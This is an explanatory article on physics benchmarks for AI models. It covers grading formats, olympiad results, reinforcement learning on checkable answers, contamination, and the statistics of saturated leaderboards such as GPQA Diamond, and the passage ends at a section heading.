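# Saturated physics benchmarks and what they show about AI models' understanding of physics

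## How physics benchmarks are built and scored

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of the questions resemble those in textbooks, exams and competitions. They are *closed-ended*, meaning each has one final answer that can be checked. For each question, the benchmark's developers supply a *reference answer*, which they consider correct. A *grader*, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, then decides whether a model's answer matches it. The score is usually the percentage of answers that match.

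*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks across all fields and describes them as tools for comparing models, finding their weak points and steering their development. Physics benchmarks carry extra weight because teachers have long used the same kind of question to judge people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that students meet these problems in the International Physics Olympiad, graduate admissions and doctoral qualifying exams. The best AI models now answer more than 90% of questions correctly on several physics and science tests. A student with such marks would normally get credit for understanding the subject, but whether a model should get the same credit depends partly on how the test is given and scored.

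### One question from statement to score

The models are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to predict the next word in a sequence of text, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explains. Given a physics question, a model writes its reply one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it. Newer models write out long working before they answer. OpenAI announced one of the first of these, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and credited its gains to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced more than 10,000 word fragments per question on average on the benchmark of the same name.

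One PHYBench question describes three small balls, each of mass m, hanging in a vertical line from a ceiling. Three light strings that do not stretch, each of length l, join the ceiling to the first ball and each ball to the next. A hammer strikes the top ball sideways and gives it a speed v₀, and the model must find the tension in the middle string at that instant. The question has a diagram for human readers, but models receive only the text.

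Just after the blow, the top ball moves sideways at v₀ while the two lower balls are still at rest. The top ball moves in a circle of radius l around its hook, so it accelerates upward at v₀²/l. Relative to the top ball, the second ball moves in a circle of radius l at speed v₀, which adds another v₀²/l upward. The third ball has no sideways motion relative to the second, so the two lower balls accelerate upward together at 2v₀²/l. The middle string must support their weight, 2mg, and give their combined mass, 2m, this acceleration. The tension is therefore 2mg + 4mv₀²/l, which is the reference answer.

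Qiu and colleagues show two wrong replies. DeepSeek-R1 gave 2mg + 2mv₀²/l, which is what you get if you leave out one of the two accelerations. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave mv₀²/(2l). That formula has no term for the balls' weight, so without a hammer blow it would give zero tension even though two balls hang from the string.

PHYBench uses a program to grade answers. The program rewrites the model's formula and the reference formula in a standard algebraic form, so a factored or rearranged version of the right answer still counts as right. Under plain accuracy scoring, both replies get 0. PHYBench also has a partial-credit score, for which the program represents each formula as a tree of symbols and operations and counts the fewest edits needed to turn the reference tree into the model's tree. It divides this count by the size of the reference tree to get a ratio r. An exact match gets 100 points,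 a ratio between 0 and 0.6 gets 60 − 100r, and a higher ratio gets 0. DeepSeek-R1's reply gets 47 points and GPT-4o's gets 13.

A physics teacher would probably agree with the ranking in this case. But the program measures only how alike two formulas look, so a slip in copying a coefficient would lose as many points as a misunderstanding that produced the same wrong coefficient. The choice of scoring rule also changes the reported result. In spring 2025 the best model on the full benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an accuracy of 36.9% and a partial-credit score of 49.5 from the same set of replies.

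### Answer formats

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because a program only has to compare letters. But with four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, and Qiu and colleagues object that a solver may reach the right option by elimination or by matching patterns.

A numerical answer is much harder to guess, but the grader needs a rule for rounding and units. *UGPhysics* (2025) presents a large benchmark of undergraduate problems and a grading program that writes each number in scientific notation, ignores the power of ten and accepts a difference of up to 1%. The program correctly matches 55 milliseconds with 0.055 seconds, but it would also accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

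Symbolic answers are formulas, and they are hard to grade because one quantity can have many correct formulas. If a problem defines the photon energy hν as the difference between two energy levels, E₂ − E₁, a correct answer may contain either expression, but a program that compares formulas using only algebra will treat them as different. The UGPhysics grader therefore checks answers with a rule-based program first, then uses a language model to recheck every answer the program rejected. Graders still make enough mistakes on symbolic answers to distort some published scores.

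Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by asking for numbers instead of formulas. One of their contributors wrote a question about the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, convert into photons inside a solid. The natural answer is a formula, so the team added values for the coupling strength, the refractive index and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two particular axion masses. Across the benchmark, they also supplied values for irrelevant quantities so that the list of inputs would not reveal the method.

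Rubric grading is the only common format that gives credit for the working. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology with two parts. The Olympiad part has 100 short-answer questions. The research part has 60 longer tasks, each graded on a list of separately checkable items worth 10 points in total, some for the final answer and some for intermediate steps. Another language model awards the points, and a score of 7 or more counts as correct. A reply can pass with significant gaps, and a correct result with no reasoning may fail. OpenAI concedes that this is less objective than checking a final answer. Its model GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the research part, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the grading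 format alone.

Few physics benchmarks are scored with rubrics so far. UGPhysics leaves out the proof, estimation and explanation problems in its source books because they have no definite answer to check against. These omissions are important when the benchmark is used to assess a model's understanding of physics.

### Repeated attempts

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, because it normally picks each fragment of text partly at random. Researchers therefore often let it try each question several times. They usually summarise the results as *mean@k*, the average accuracy over k attempts at each question, or *pass@k*, the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts.

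Suppose a model attempts each of four questions four times. It gets the first question right four times, the second three times, the third once and the fourth never. Eight of its 16 attempts are correct, so its mean@4 is 50%. It solved three of the four questions at least once, so its pass@4 is 75%.

Mean@k is closer to what a user gets from asking once, while pass@k shows what a model can achieve if a person or program can pick out the correct attempt. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 116 expert-written physics questions that had passed a check for errors. The model's mean@4 was 78.7% and its pass@4 was 91.4%, a gap of 12.7 percentage points.

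Guessing can inflate pass@k on multiple-choice tests. A program that guesses at random among four options has a mean@4 of about 25% but a pass@4 of about 68% (1 − 0.75⁴), because pass@4 only requires at least one of its four guesses to be right. This problem nearly disappears when the answers are formulas or long decimal numbers.

Some results come from a single run. To save time and money, Chandra and colleagues gave each system their 50 problems only once per test condition, and they warn that this makes the results uncertain. One lucky or unlucky answer out of 50 changes a score by two percentage points.

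### The main tests

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes typical reasoning benchmarks as text-only and easy to grade, with problems that a human expert can solve in several hours. The main physics benchmarks fit this description fairly closely, though their hardest problems take an expert longer. Together, they range roughly from coursework to research.

| Test | Source of the questions | Size | Answer format |
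|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate exercise books | 5,520 problems, each in Chinese and English | Seven types, including numbers, formulas and multiple choice |
| PHYBench | Exercises from high-school to Physics Olympiad level, adapted by Peking University students | 500 problems | One formula |
| GPQA Diamond | New questions from experts in physics, chemistry and biology | 198 questions, 86 of them in physics | Multiple choice with four options |
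| HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | New graduate-level questions from experts | 230 questions, 202 of them text-only | Multiple choice or short answer |
| CritPt | New questions from experts in most frontier areas of physics | 70 challenges | Definite final answer; official answers not public |
| TheoPhysEval | Unpublished calculations from research physicists | 50 problems | Mostly numbers |

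The details for HLE-Physics and CritPt come from Ansari and colleagues, who examined both tests along with UGPhysics, PHYBench and two others.

The UGPhysics team scanned exercise books, corrected the scans by hand and split multi-part problems into separate questions. Qiu and colleagues had 178 physics students write and adapt problems, had 81 students try them out, and kept 500 of the 757 problems. For TheoPhysEval, contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed something in it. One problem moves a published black-hole calculation from five spacetime dimensions to four, which requires adapting the equations and solving them again by computer. A co-author of the original paper needed about a day to do this. The systems that attempt TheoPhysEval are *agents*, language models running in software that lets them write and execute code and, in one version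 of the test, search the web, so a score reflects both the model and its tools.

GPQA Diamond is the test that AI companies and news reports cite most readily. Its questions come from a larger set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the selection kept only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and that most non-experts got wrong. On the larger set, skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. A GPQA Diamond score covers chemistry and biology as well as physics, so it is easy to misread as a physics score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 86 questions in physics (43% of the test), 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology.

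A combined score can hide large differences between physics, chemistry and biology. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 64.7% in chemistry and 69.2% in biology, for a combined score of 77.3%. Early in 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that every reasoning model it covered scored more than 25 percentage points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. It suggests that many of the physics questions can be broken into fairly simple mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology questions depend more on specialised knowledge. If so, the high physics scores depend a good deal on mathematical skill.

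The GPQA Diamond scores available for the newest models combine physics with other subjects. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard because the leading ones all score too close to the top for the test to separate them. A score of 96.3% means about seven wrong answers out of 198. Even if all seven were in physics, the model would have answered about 79 of the 86 physics questions correctly, or 92%.

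All six tests in the table grade the final answer. A model that writes 2mg + 4mv₀²/l for the three hanging balls gets full marks whether it understood why a ball that is still at rest must already be accelerating, drew on a similar exercise in its training data, or did some of both. This leaves open how much a high score shows about a model's understanding of physics.

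## How models reached the top of physics examinations

When GPQA came out in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39% of its questions correctly, while experts scored 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. OpenAI published these figures without saying whether they refer to the full set or the Diamond selection, so Vals AI's scores are a better guide to the pace of improvement. Vals AI gave the Diamond questions to more than a hundred models with the same instructions. GPT-3.5 scored 31%, not much better than guessing. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 50%, o1 reached 73%, GPT-5 86%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, 92%. By September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all scored about 95%.

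Separate scores for GPQA's physics questions are rare. LLM Stats' *GPQA Physics* leaderboard has one entry, OpenAI's own score for o1. Physics olympiads provide a better record, because they set new problems every year and publish the marks of human contestants.

### The olympiad record

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is a yearly competition for school students. Its five-hour theory exam has three long problems worth 10 points each. Contestants also sit an experimental exam, which AI evaluations leave out. In 2025, 37 of the 406 contestants won gold medals, and the best theory score was 29.2 out of 30.

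In *HiPhO*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran 30 models on 13 recent olympiad exams, including the 2025 IPhO theory exam. GPT-4o scored 10.2 on the IPhO exam, enough for bronze. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top model score, 22.7, which was enough for gold, though 21 of the 37 human gold medallists did better. In *Physics Supernova* (2025), an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher, with human experts marking its answers.

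Six months later, models had closed the gap with the best students. Huang (*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, 2026) built an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran it five times on the 2025 exam, after correcting three errors in the exam and its official solutions. The agent got full marks every time under human marking. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (*ScienceArena*, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could score 29.45 without such an agent.

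| System, on the 2025 IPhO theory exam | Score out of 30 | Grader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | AI model | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | Human experts | *Physics Supernova* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | AI model | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | Human experts | Zhao and colleagues |
| Agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | Human experts | *Physics Supernova* |
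| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 26.3 | AI model | Google's figure, quoted by Huang |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.45 | AI model | Zhao and colleagues |
| Agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 in all five runs | Human | Huang |

The three scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by almost three points, so a gap of that size between two systems may come from the marking or from how a team gave the model the figures. Yu and colleagues give full credit for a correct final answer regardless of the working, which Huang argues inflates scores. The papers also disagree on the score needed for a gold medal. *Physics Supernova* puts the lowest theory score among gold medallists at 19.4 and the median at 22.8, while Zhao and colleagues set the gold threshold at 23.4, by which a score of 22.7 would have earned silver.

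Models scored even higher on the newest exam, from July 2026. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models, and six of them scored 29.75 out of 30, as graded by an AI model. Huawei officially entered its assistant, Celia. It scored 28.6 under the organisers' marking criteria, according to company publicity published by 千龙网 as *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026).

Other olympiad exams are still hard for models. On the 2025 European olympiad, the best score in Zhao and colleagues' tests was 23.6 out of 30. GLM-5.1, one of the six models that scored 29.75 on the IPhO, got 8.2. On *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems in Chinese and English, the best model got only 33.7% of the answers right. Every model scored higher for its intermediate steps than for its final answers, so many of the failed solutions were partly valid.

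### Textbooks and worked solutions

Companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, so the most detailed evidence about what raised the scores comes from smaller models whose training methods researchers have published.

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, where physics textbooks, lecture notes, past exams and worked solutions are available. To predict the next line of a worked solution, a model has to learn which formulas usually go with which situations and how the algebra continues from there.

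Larger models do better on olympiad physics. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). Accuracy rose from about 6% for the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, to about 20% for the largest, with 32 billion. That is still far below a gold-medal score, so high scores required more than a larger model trained on a lot of text.

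### Longer working

Models improved partly by writing out their working. A model that has to state its answer at once must get from the question to the result without writing any intermediate steps. If it can first write down that the two lower balls in the PHYBench problem accelerate upward at 2v₀²/l, that result becomes part of the text it is continuing, and finding the tension takes only a short further calculation.

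Vals AI tested several models with and without an optional "thinking" mode, which makes them write more before they answer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% with it and 80% without it, and used about 10,500 word fragments per question instead of 2,000. The difference was much larger for Grok 4 Fast, which scored 85% with the mode on and 62% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77% with it on and 82% with it off, but it used about 6,300 fragments per question either way, so the mode can't have changed the amount of working much. Vals AI also told every model to reason step by step, so even the short replies contained some working. These comparisons therefore show the benefit of long working over short working, and the benefit over no working is probably greater.

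Models also score higher when a problem is broken up. Zhao and colleagues gave four models multi-part problems from four exams, either whole or one part at a time. The models scored higher with one part at a time in all 16 comparisons. On the 2025 IPhO, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 19.9 to 22.7.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Being able to write long working helps a model little if the working is poor. Reinforcement learning changes the working a model writes. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

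*P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained open models this way on 8,033 physics problems. About half came from olympiads up to 2023, and the rest from textbooks and competition guides. A program backed up by a language model checked the final answers, much as in UGPhysics. The models received a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to one problem and two of them have the right answer. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each solution's weight is its own reward minus this average, so the two right solutions get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six wrong ones get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training makes the word fragments in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. Luo and colleagues also divide the weights by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.43,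 which gives +1.73 and −0.58. This keeps the spread of the weights the same for easy and hard problems.

If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the choice of problems matters. Luo and colleagues had a model try each problem 72 times and dropped those it solved more than 70% of the time. They had a stronger model check the problems that were never solved, because some lacked figures or values, and dropped any that the stronger model could not repair. As training went on, they lowered the 70% limit so that the model trained on harder problems.

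The larger of the two models reached gold-medal scores on 12 of the 13 exams in HiPhO. It also gained 8 points on the Olympiad part of FrontierScience, improving in chemistry and biology as well as physics, so some of what it learned carried over to other subjects.

In this stage, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a physics simulator instead of human-written problems. The simulator generated random arrangements of blocks, pulleys, springs and other objects, and the researchers turned the results into about 6,400 questions. This training raised the smallest Qwen2.5 model from 5.7% to 13.2% on the IPhO mechanics questions and the largest from 19.8% to 25.2%. A newer model, Qwen3-30B, went from 35.6% to 40.0%. A gain of 4.4 points on 77 questions is only three or four more correct answers, but all five models improved. Qwen3-30B's solutions also grew longer as its accuracy rose, so reinforcement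 learning probably works in part by teaching a model to write out more steps.

The reward in both projects depends only on the final answer. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same +0.75 as a sound one. A solution that uses the right principles but has an error in the last line gets −0.25, and training makes all of its steps slightly less likely, including the correct ones. Over thousands of problems, training should still favour sound reasoning, because it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But the reward does not correct a wrong assumption that regularly leads to the right answer.

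Prabhudesai and colleagues found that some of their questions could be answered correctly using the wrong physics. In one example, a block of mass m moves on a movable wedge of mass M. The correct solution accounts for how the two move together, but a weaker model can treat them as a single lump of mass M + m and still get the right number. To find such questions, the team reran the simulation behind each one with a part removed or with moving joints locked. They discarded the questions whose answers stayed the same, about 15% of the total. Problems from printed textbooks have no simulator behind them, so an expert would have to check for possible shortcuts by hand.

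Reinforcement learning of this kind also favours closed-ended questions. Luo and colleagues removed problems that asked for proofs or diagrams because their graders couldn't check them. Benchmarks such as UGPhysics leave out such problems too, so the training questions are very similar in form to the test questions. A model's scores may therefore rise faster than its ability to do work that is harder to grade.

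### More attempts and better tools

Developers can also raise scores after training by using more computation on each question. Huang's agent is an example. In one part of the second IPhO problem, solvers must find the force on a mass that has moved slightly away from its central position. The force pushes the mass further out, but in 5 of 20 first drafts, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a minus sign, which would make the force pull the mass back.

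The agent wrote four drafts for each part of this problem. It asked the model to compare them in pairs, find any errors and write a corrected version, and then did the same with the two corrected versions. Whenever only one draft in a pair had the right sign, the model kept that sign. The final answer would then be wrong only if all four drafts were wrong. If each draft has a 25% chance of error and the errors are independent, that happens about once in 250 times (0.25⁴). This method can turn a high pass@k into a high score on a single submitted answer, provided the model can recognise the better draft.

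Tools help most with figures. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 86% of the marks on text-only problems but 67% on problems with data in a plot. Huang let the model write Python code to locate points in an image and measure the distances between them, taking each measurement three times and using the median. For the second problem, which needed no measurements, Huang turned the code tool off because the model's arithmetic was reliable enough without it.

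Most of the improvement on the 2025 exam seems to have come from the models themselves. In *Physics Supernova*, the agent added about two points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Without such help, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about six points more than that agent, although an AI judge marked its answers and human experts marked the agent's.

### Contamination

High scores may also result from *contamination*, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

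Contamination usually happens by accident. Olympiad solutions end up on public websites, students discuss them in forums, and AI companies collect text from the web. A model's official "knowledge cutoff" doesn't rule it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025, six months before the 2025 IPhO, but Google released it in February 2026. Huang explains that the cutoff usually refers to the first and largest stage of training. A company may use newer material in later stages, including reinforcement learning. He warns that the perfect score he reported may be partly due to contamination.

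People with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. This finds exact copies but can easily miss rewritten ones. The question about three hanging balls might appear in a Chinese exercise book as three beads on a cord, with numbers in place of letters. The two versions would share no long run of words, yet anyone who had seen the solution to one could solve the other. Finding such pairs requires comparing the meanings of questions and deciding how similar two must be to count as copies. A loose limit would include every exercise on strings and circular motion, while a strict one would miss many rewritten questions. The problem is especially serious for UGPhysics and PHYBench, which draw on existing exercises.

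Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they look in a model's answers for signs that it has seen the test questions. If a model can complete the second half of a question word for word, it has almost certainly seen the question before, but this check only catches exact copies. They can also compare scores on public and withheld questions. OpenAI published 160 of the more than 700 questions in FrontierScience and withheld the rest to track contamination. Researchers can also alter a question and see whether the model still solves it.

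One can also check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on exams from before and after its release, but the results can be hard to interpret. In Yu and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 23.7 on the 2024 IPhO and 15.7 on the 2025 one, while the gold-medal line for humans fell only from 20.8 to 19.7. Contamination from the 2024 exam could explain o3's drop, but so could the 2025 exam's demand for careful measurements from figures, which many models are bad at. GPT-5 had at least as much opportunity to see the 2024 exam, yet it scored 20.2 on that exam and 22.3 on the 2025 one.

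Leaked answers can't explain all of the rise in olympiad scores. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out before the 2025 IPhO, so neither could have trained on its problems, yet GPT-4o's score was at bronze-medal level and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 12 points higher, at gold-medal level.

The later rise from about 23 points to 30 on the same exam is less certain, because the newer models could have seen it. However, the 14 models Zhao and colleagues tested had all come out by May 2026, two months before the 2026 exam, and all 14 scored higher on that exam than on the 2025 one. If they had mainly been recalling the 2025 exam, they would more likely have scored higher on that one. Zhao and colleagues caution that release dates don't prove a model never saw an exam, since a company can update a model without changing its name. They also gave some models the original images for the 2026 exam but only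 text for the 2025 one, and the 2026 exam may have been easier. Even so, contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the near-perfect IPhO scores. TheoPhysEval provides a further check by using unpublished problems and doing some runs without web access.

The GPQA scores are harder to judge. GPQA's questions have been public and unchanged since 2023, and all the models that score about 95% are much newer. Contamination could account for part of the rise from 39%, but there is no good estimate of how much. It probably doesn't account for most of the rise, because scores on new olympiad exams rose steeply over the same period.

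### Memorised answers and memorised methods

A model that has never seen a question may still rely heavily on memory. Suppose the hammer in the PHYBench problem hits the middle ball instead of the top one. At that instant, the top ball has no acceleration, the middle ball accelerates upward at v₀²/l and the bottom ball at 2v₀²/l, so the tension in the middle string is 2mg + 3mv₀²/l. A model that had memorised the original answer would write 4 instead of 3, but one that had memorised the method of finding each ball's acceleration relative to the one above and adding them up would get the new problem right.

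Memorised methods and formulas don't count as contamination, because students also learn them from textbooks and do better in exams after practising them. The IPhO sets new problems every year but draws them from a standard syllabus, so a solver who recognises the type of problem already has much of the solution. Searching for copied questions can't measure how much a model relies on this recognition.

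The dependence becomes visible when a problem looks familiar but differs in an important way. Huang suspects this caused the stray minus sign. In most textbook problems where a force is proportional to displacement, as with a spring, the force pulls the object back and the formula has a minus sign. Reinforcement learning on many such problems may have trained the model to add the sign by default. In the next part of the same IPhO problem, the model only needed to copy the correct formula, yet 5 of 20 drafts added the minus sign again. Whatever the cause, a solver who had pictured the mass moving away from the centre would probably have noticed the mistake. The agent corrected it when merging the drafts and still scored 30 out of 30.

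## What a score near the maximum can and cannot show

Huang's agent got 30 out of 30 on the 2025 IPhO theory exam, so a better agent could only have matched it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test *saturated* when the top models' scores are near the highest attainable score and too close together to tell apart statistically. If the scores bunch together well below that maximum, it calls the test stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, gives the example of ARC-AGI V1, a set of abstract puzzles.

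### Three uses of the word

People call a test saturated for three reasons. The most obvious is that scores are close to 100%. For example, the top model in Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table got 189 of the 198 questions right.

Faulty questions can leave a model with no room to improve before it reaches 100%. If four of the 198 reference answers were wrong, a model that solved every question correctly would score 194, or 98%. A higher score would be suspicious, because the model would have to match a wrong answer, either by luck or because it had seen the answer in training. Vals AI's table includes no estimate of how many questions are faulty, so readers can't tell how many of the nine misses were the model's mistakes.

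The third reason is that the test can't separate the best models, which can happen at any score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compared tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect top scores. On most of the writing tests, and on some ambiguous question-answering tests, the leading models' scores were just as close together but well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to prompts that don't fully determine what counts as a good answer. Questions in most physics benchmarks have one definite answer, so the ceiling should be 100% minus the points lost to faulty questions.

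### How precise a GPQA Diamond score is

In September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's table were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. The gap between first and third is 0.75 percentage points, or one and a half questions. Half a question is possible because Vals AI asks every question under two sets of instructions, one with worked examples, and apparently averages the results.

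*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 95% on 198 questions, that is about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 92% to 98%.

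Both scores vary by chance, so the standard error of the gap between them is larger than the standard error of either score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, it is about 2.2 points. The gap would have to exceed 4.3 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it is less than a fifth of that. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not significantly different from that of any of the next 23 models in the table, down to GPT-5.6 Terra at 90.9%. Those models include Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025.

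Changing the evaluator affects the score about as much as switching among the top three models. Vals AI gives Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.4%, while Artificial Analysis gives it 95.3%, possibly with different settings. The true uncertainty may also be larger than the formula implies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

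### Comparing models question by question

Both models answered the same questions, but the calculation above uses only their totals, as if they had sat different exams. Comparing their answers question by question can reveal differences that the totals can't.

Suppose model A answers 189 questions correctly and model B answers 183. The gap of 3 percentage points is not statistically significant if we look only at the totals. But if A solved every question that B solved, the models differ on just six questions, all of which A got right. If the models were equally good, which one solved each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and six tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that A is better. If instead A alone solved 15 questions and B alone solved nine, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven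 about 31% of the time.

The method works because models tend to get the same questions wrong. A question that both models get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the comparison, so the result depends less on which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much question-by-question comparison and repeated attempts reduce noise across many pairs of models. In one example, two models each solve about half of a 164-question programming test. If only their total scores are compared, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing answers question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated attempts at each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated attempts help because they average out the randomness in a model's answers, which in Wang's data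 was usually a larger source of noise in these comparisons than the choice of questions.

But even this method has trouble separating models that score near the maximum. If Gemini 3.1 Pro misses nine questions in a single run, a rival can do better on only those nine. For a significant result, the rival would have to get at least six of them right and make no new mistakes, which means scoring at least 98.5%. If four of the nine had wrong reference answers, a model with perfect physics could gain only five. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, which is too often for a significant result, so the test could never show from one run of each that this model was better.

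Leaderboards add another problem because they compare many models at once. The top 24 models in Vals AI's table form 276 pairs. Even if all 24 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would produce about 14 apparent differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to correct for this while still comparing models question by question, using six models and 1,497 shared questions. Without such an analysis, neither GPQA leaderboard's ranking is enough to order the leading models by ability.

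### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then calculated an index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks, which the team classes as high or very high saturation.

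That count depends on a debatable adjustment. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the team used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 198 questions counts as if it had 14. The scores in Vals AI's September table give GPQA Diamond an index of 0.97 (very high) with this adjustment and 0.64 (moderate) without it. Across the study, 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when the team used full test sizes, although the benchmarks' ranking changed little. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a saturated test from one on which progress has stalled.

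The study's most consistent findings are that older tests and smaller tests are more saturated. The effect of size follows partly from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error. The effect of age was modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older tests are more saturated because developers gradually tune their models to them. Older tests may also be easier, because their authors wrote them to challenge weaker models.

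Some common precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with closed-ended ones. Private tests were also about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to support a conclusion. Keeping questions private can still prevent contamination, which is why Vals AI does so with its own tests, according to *About Vals*.

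### A university exam at its ceiling

A study at University College London shows saturation in ordinary physics coursework. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave models university questions in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Each model wrote three separate solutions to every question, and people marked them against a mark scheme. Unlike most benchmarks, the exam gave credit for working, and a correct final number reached through faulty steps got no marks.

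In late 2025, the team tested four models on 18 questions, six from each subject.

| Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model that Google built for speed and low cost. It scored lowest in classical mechanics and electromagnetism, but it got full marks in quantum mechanics, ahead of two newer models. Donaldson and colleagues explain this as a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when the questions are too easy for every model, so the scores can't reflect a stronger model's advantage.

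The reported standard error of zero for each perfect score means only that the marks didn't vary, not that the model would solve every quantum mechanics question at this level. A model that could fully solve only 61% of such questions would still get six randomly chosen ones right about one time in 20.

The few lost marks in electromagnetism had very different causes. In one question, models often lost a mark for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, even though their answers relied on this fact. Donaldson and colleagues blame the mark scheme rather than the models' physics. In another question, models calculated the magnetic flux correctly but got the direction of the induced current wrong. Finding that direction requires the right-hand rule. Nearly all earlier models scored exactly 10 out of 11 on this question, and the newest ones still got the direction wrong some of the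 time.

The electromagnetism questions carried 49 marks in total, so losing one mark lowers the score by about two percentage points. GPT-5.1's 98.0% means it lost an average of one mark per set of solutions. The percentage alone doesn't show whether it lost that mark for not stating a fact or for failing to work out a direction in space.

### What an average hides

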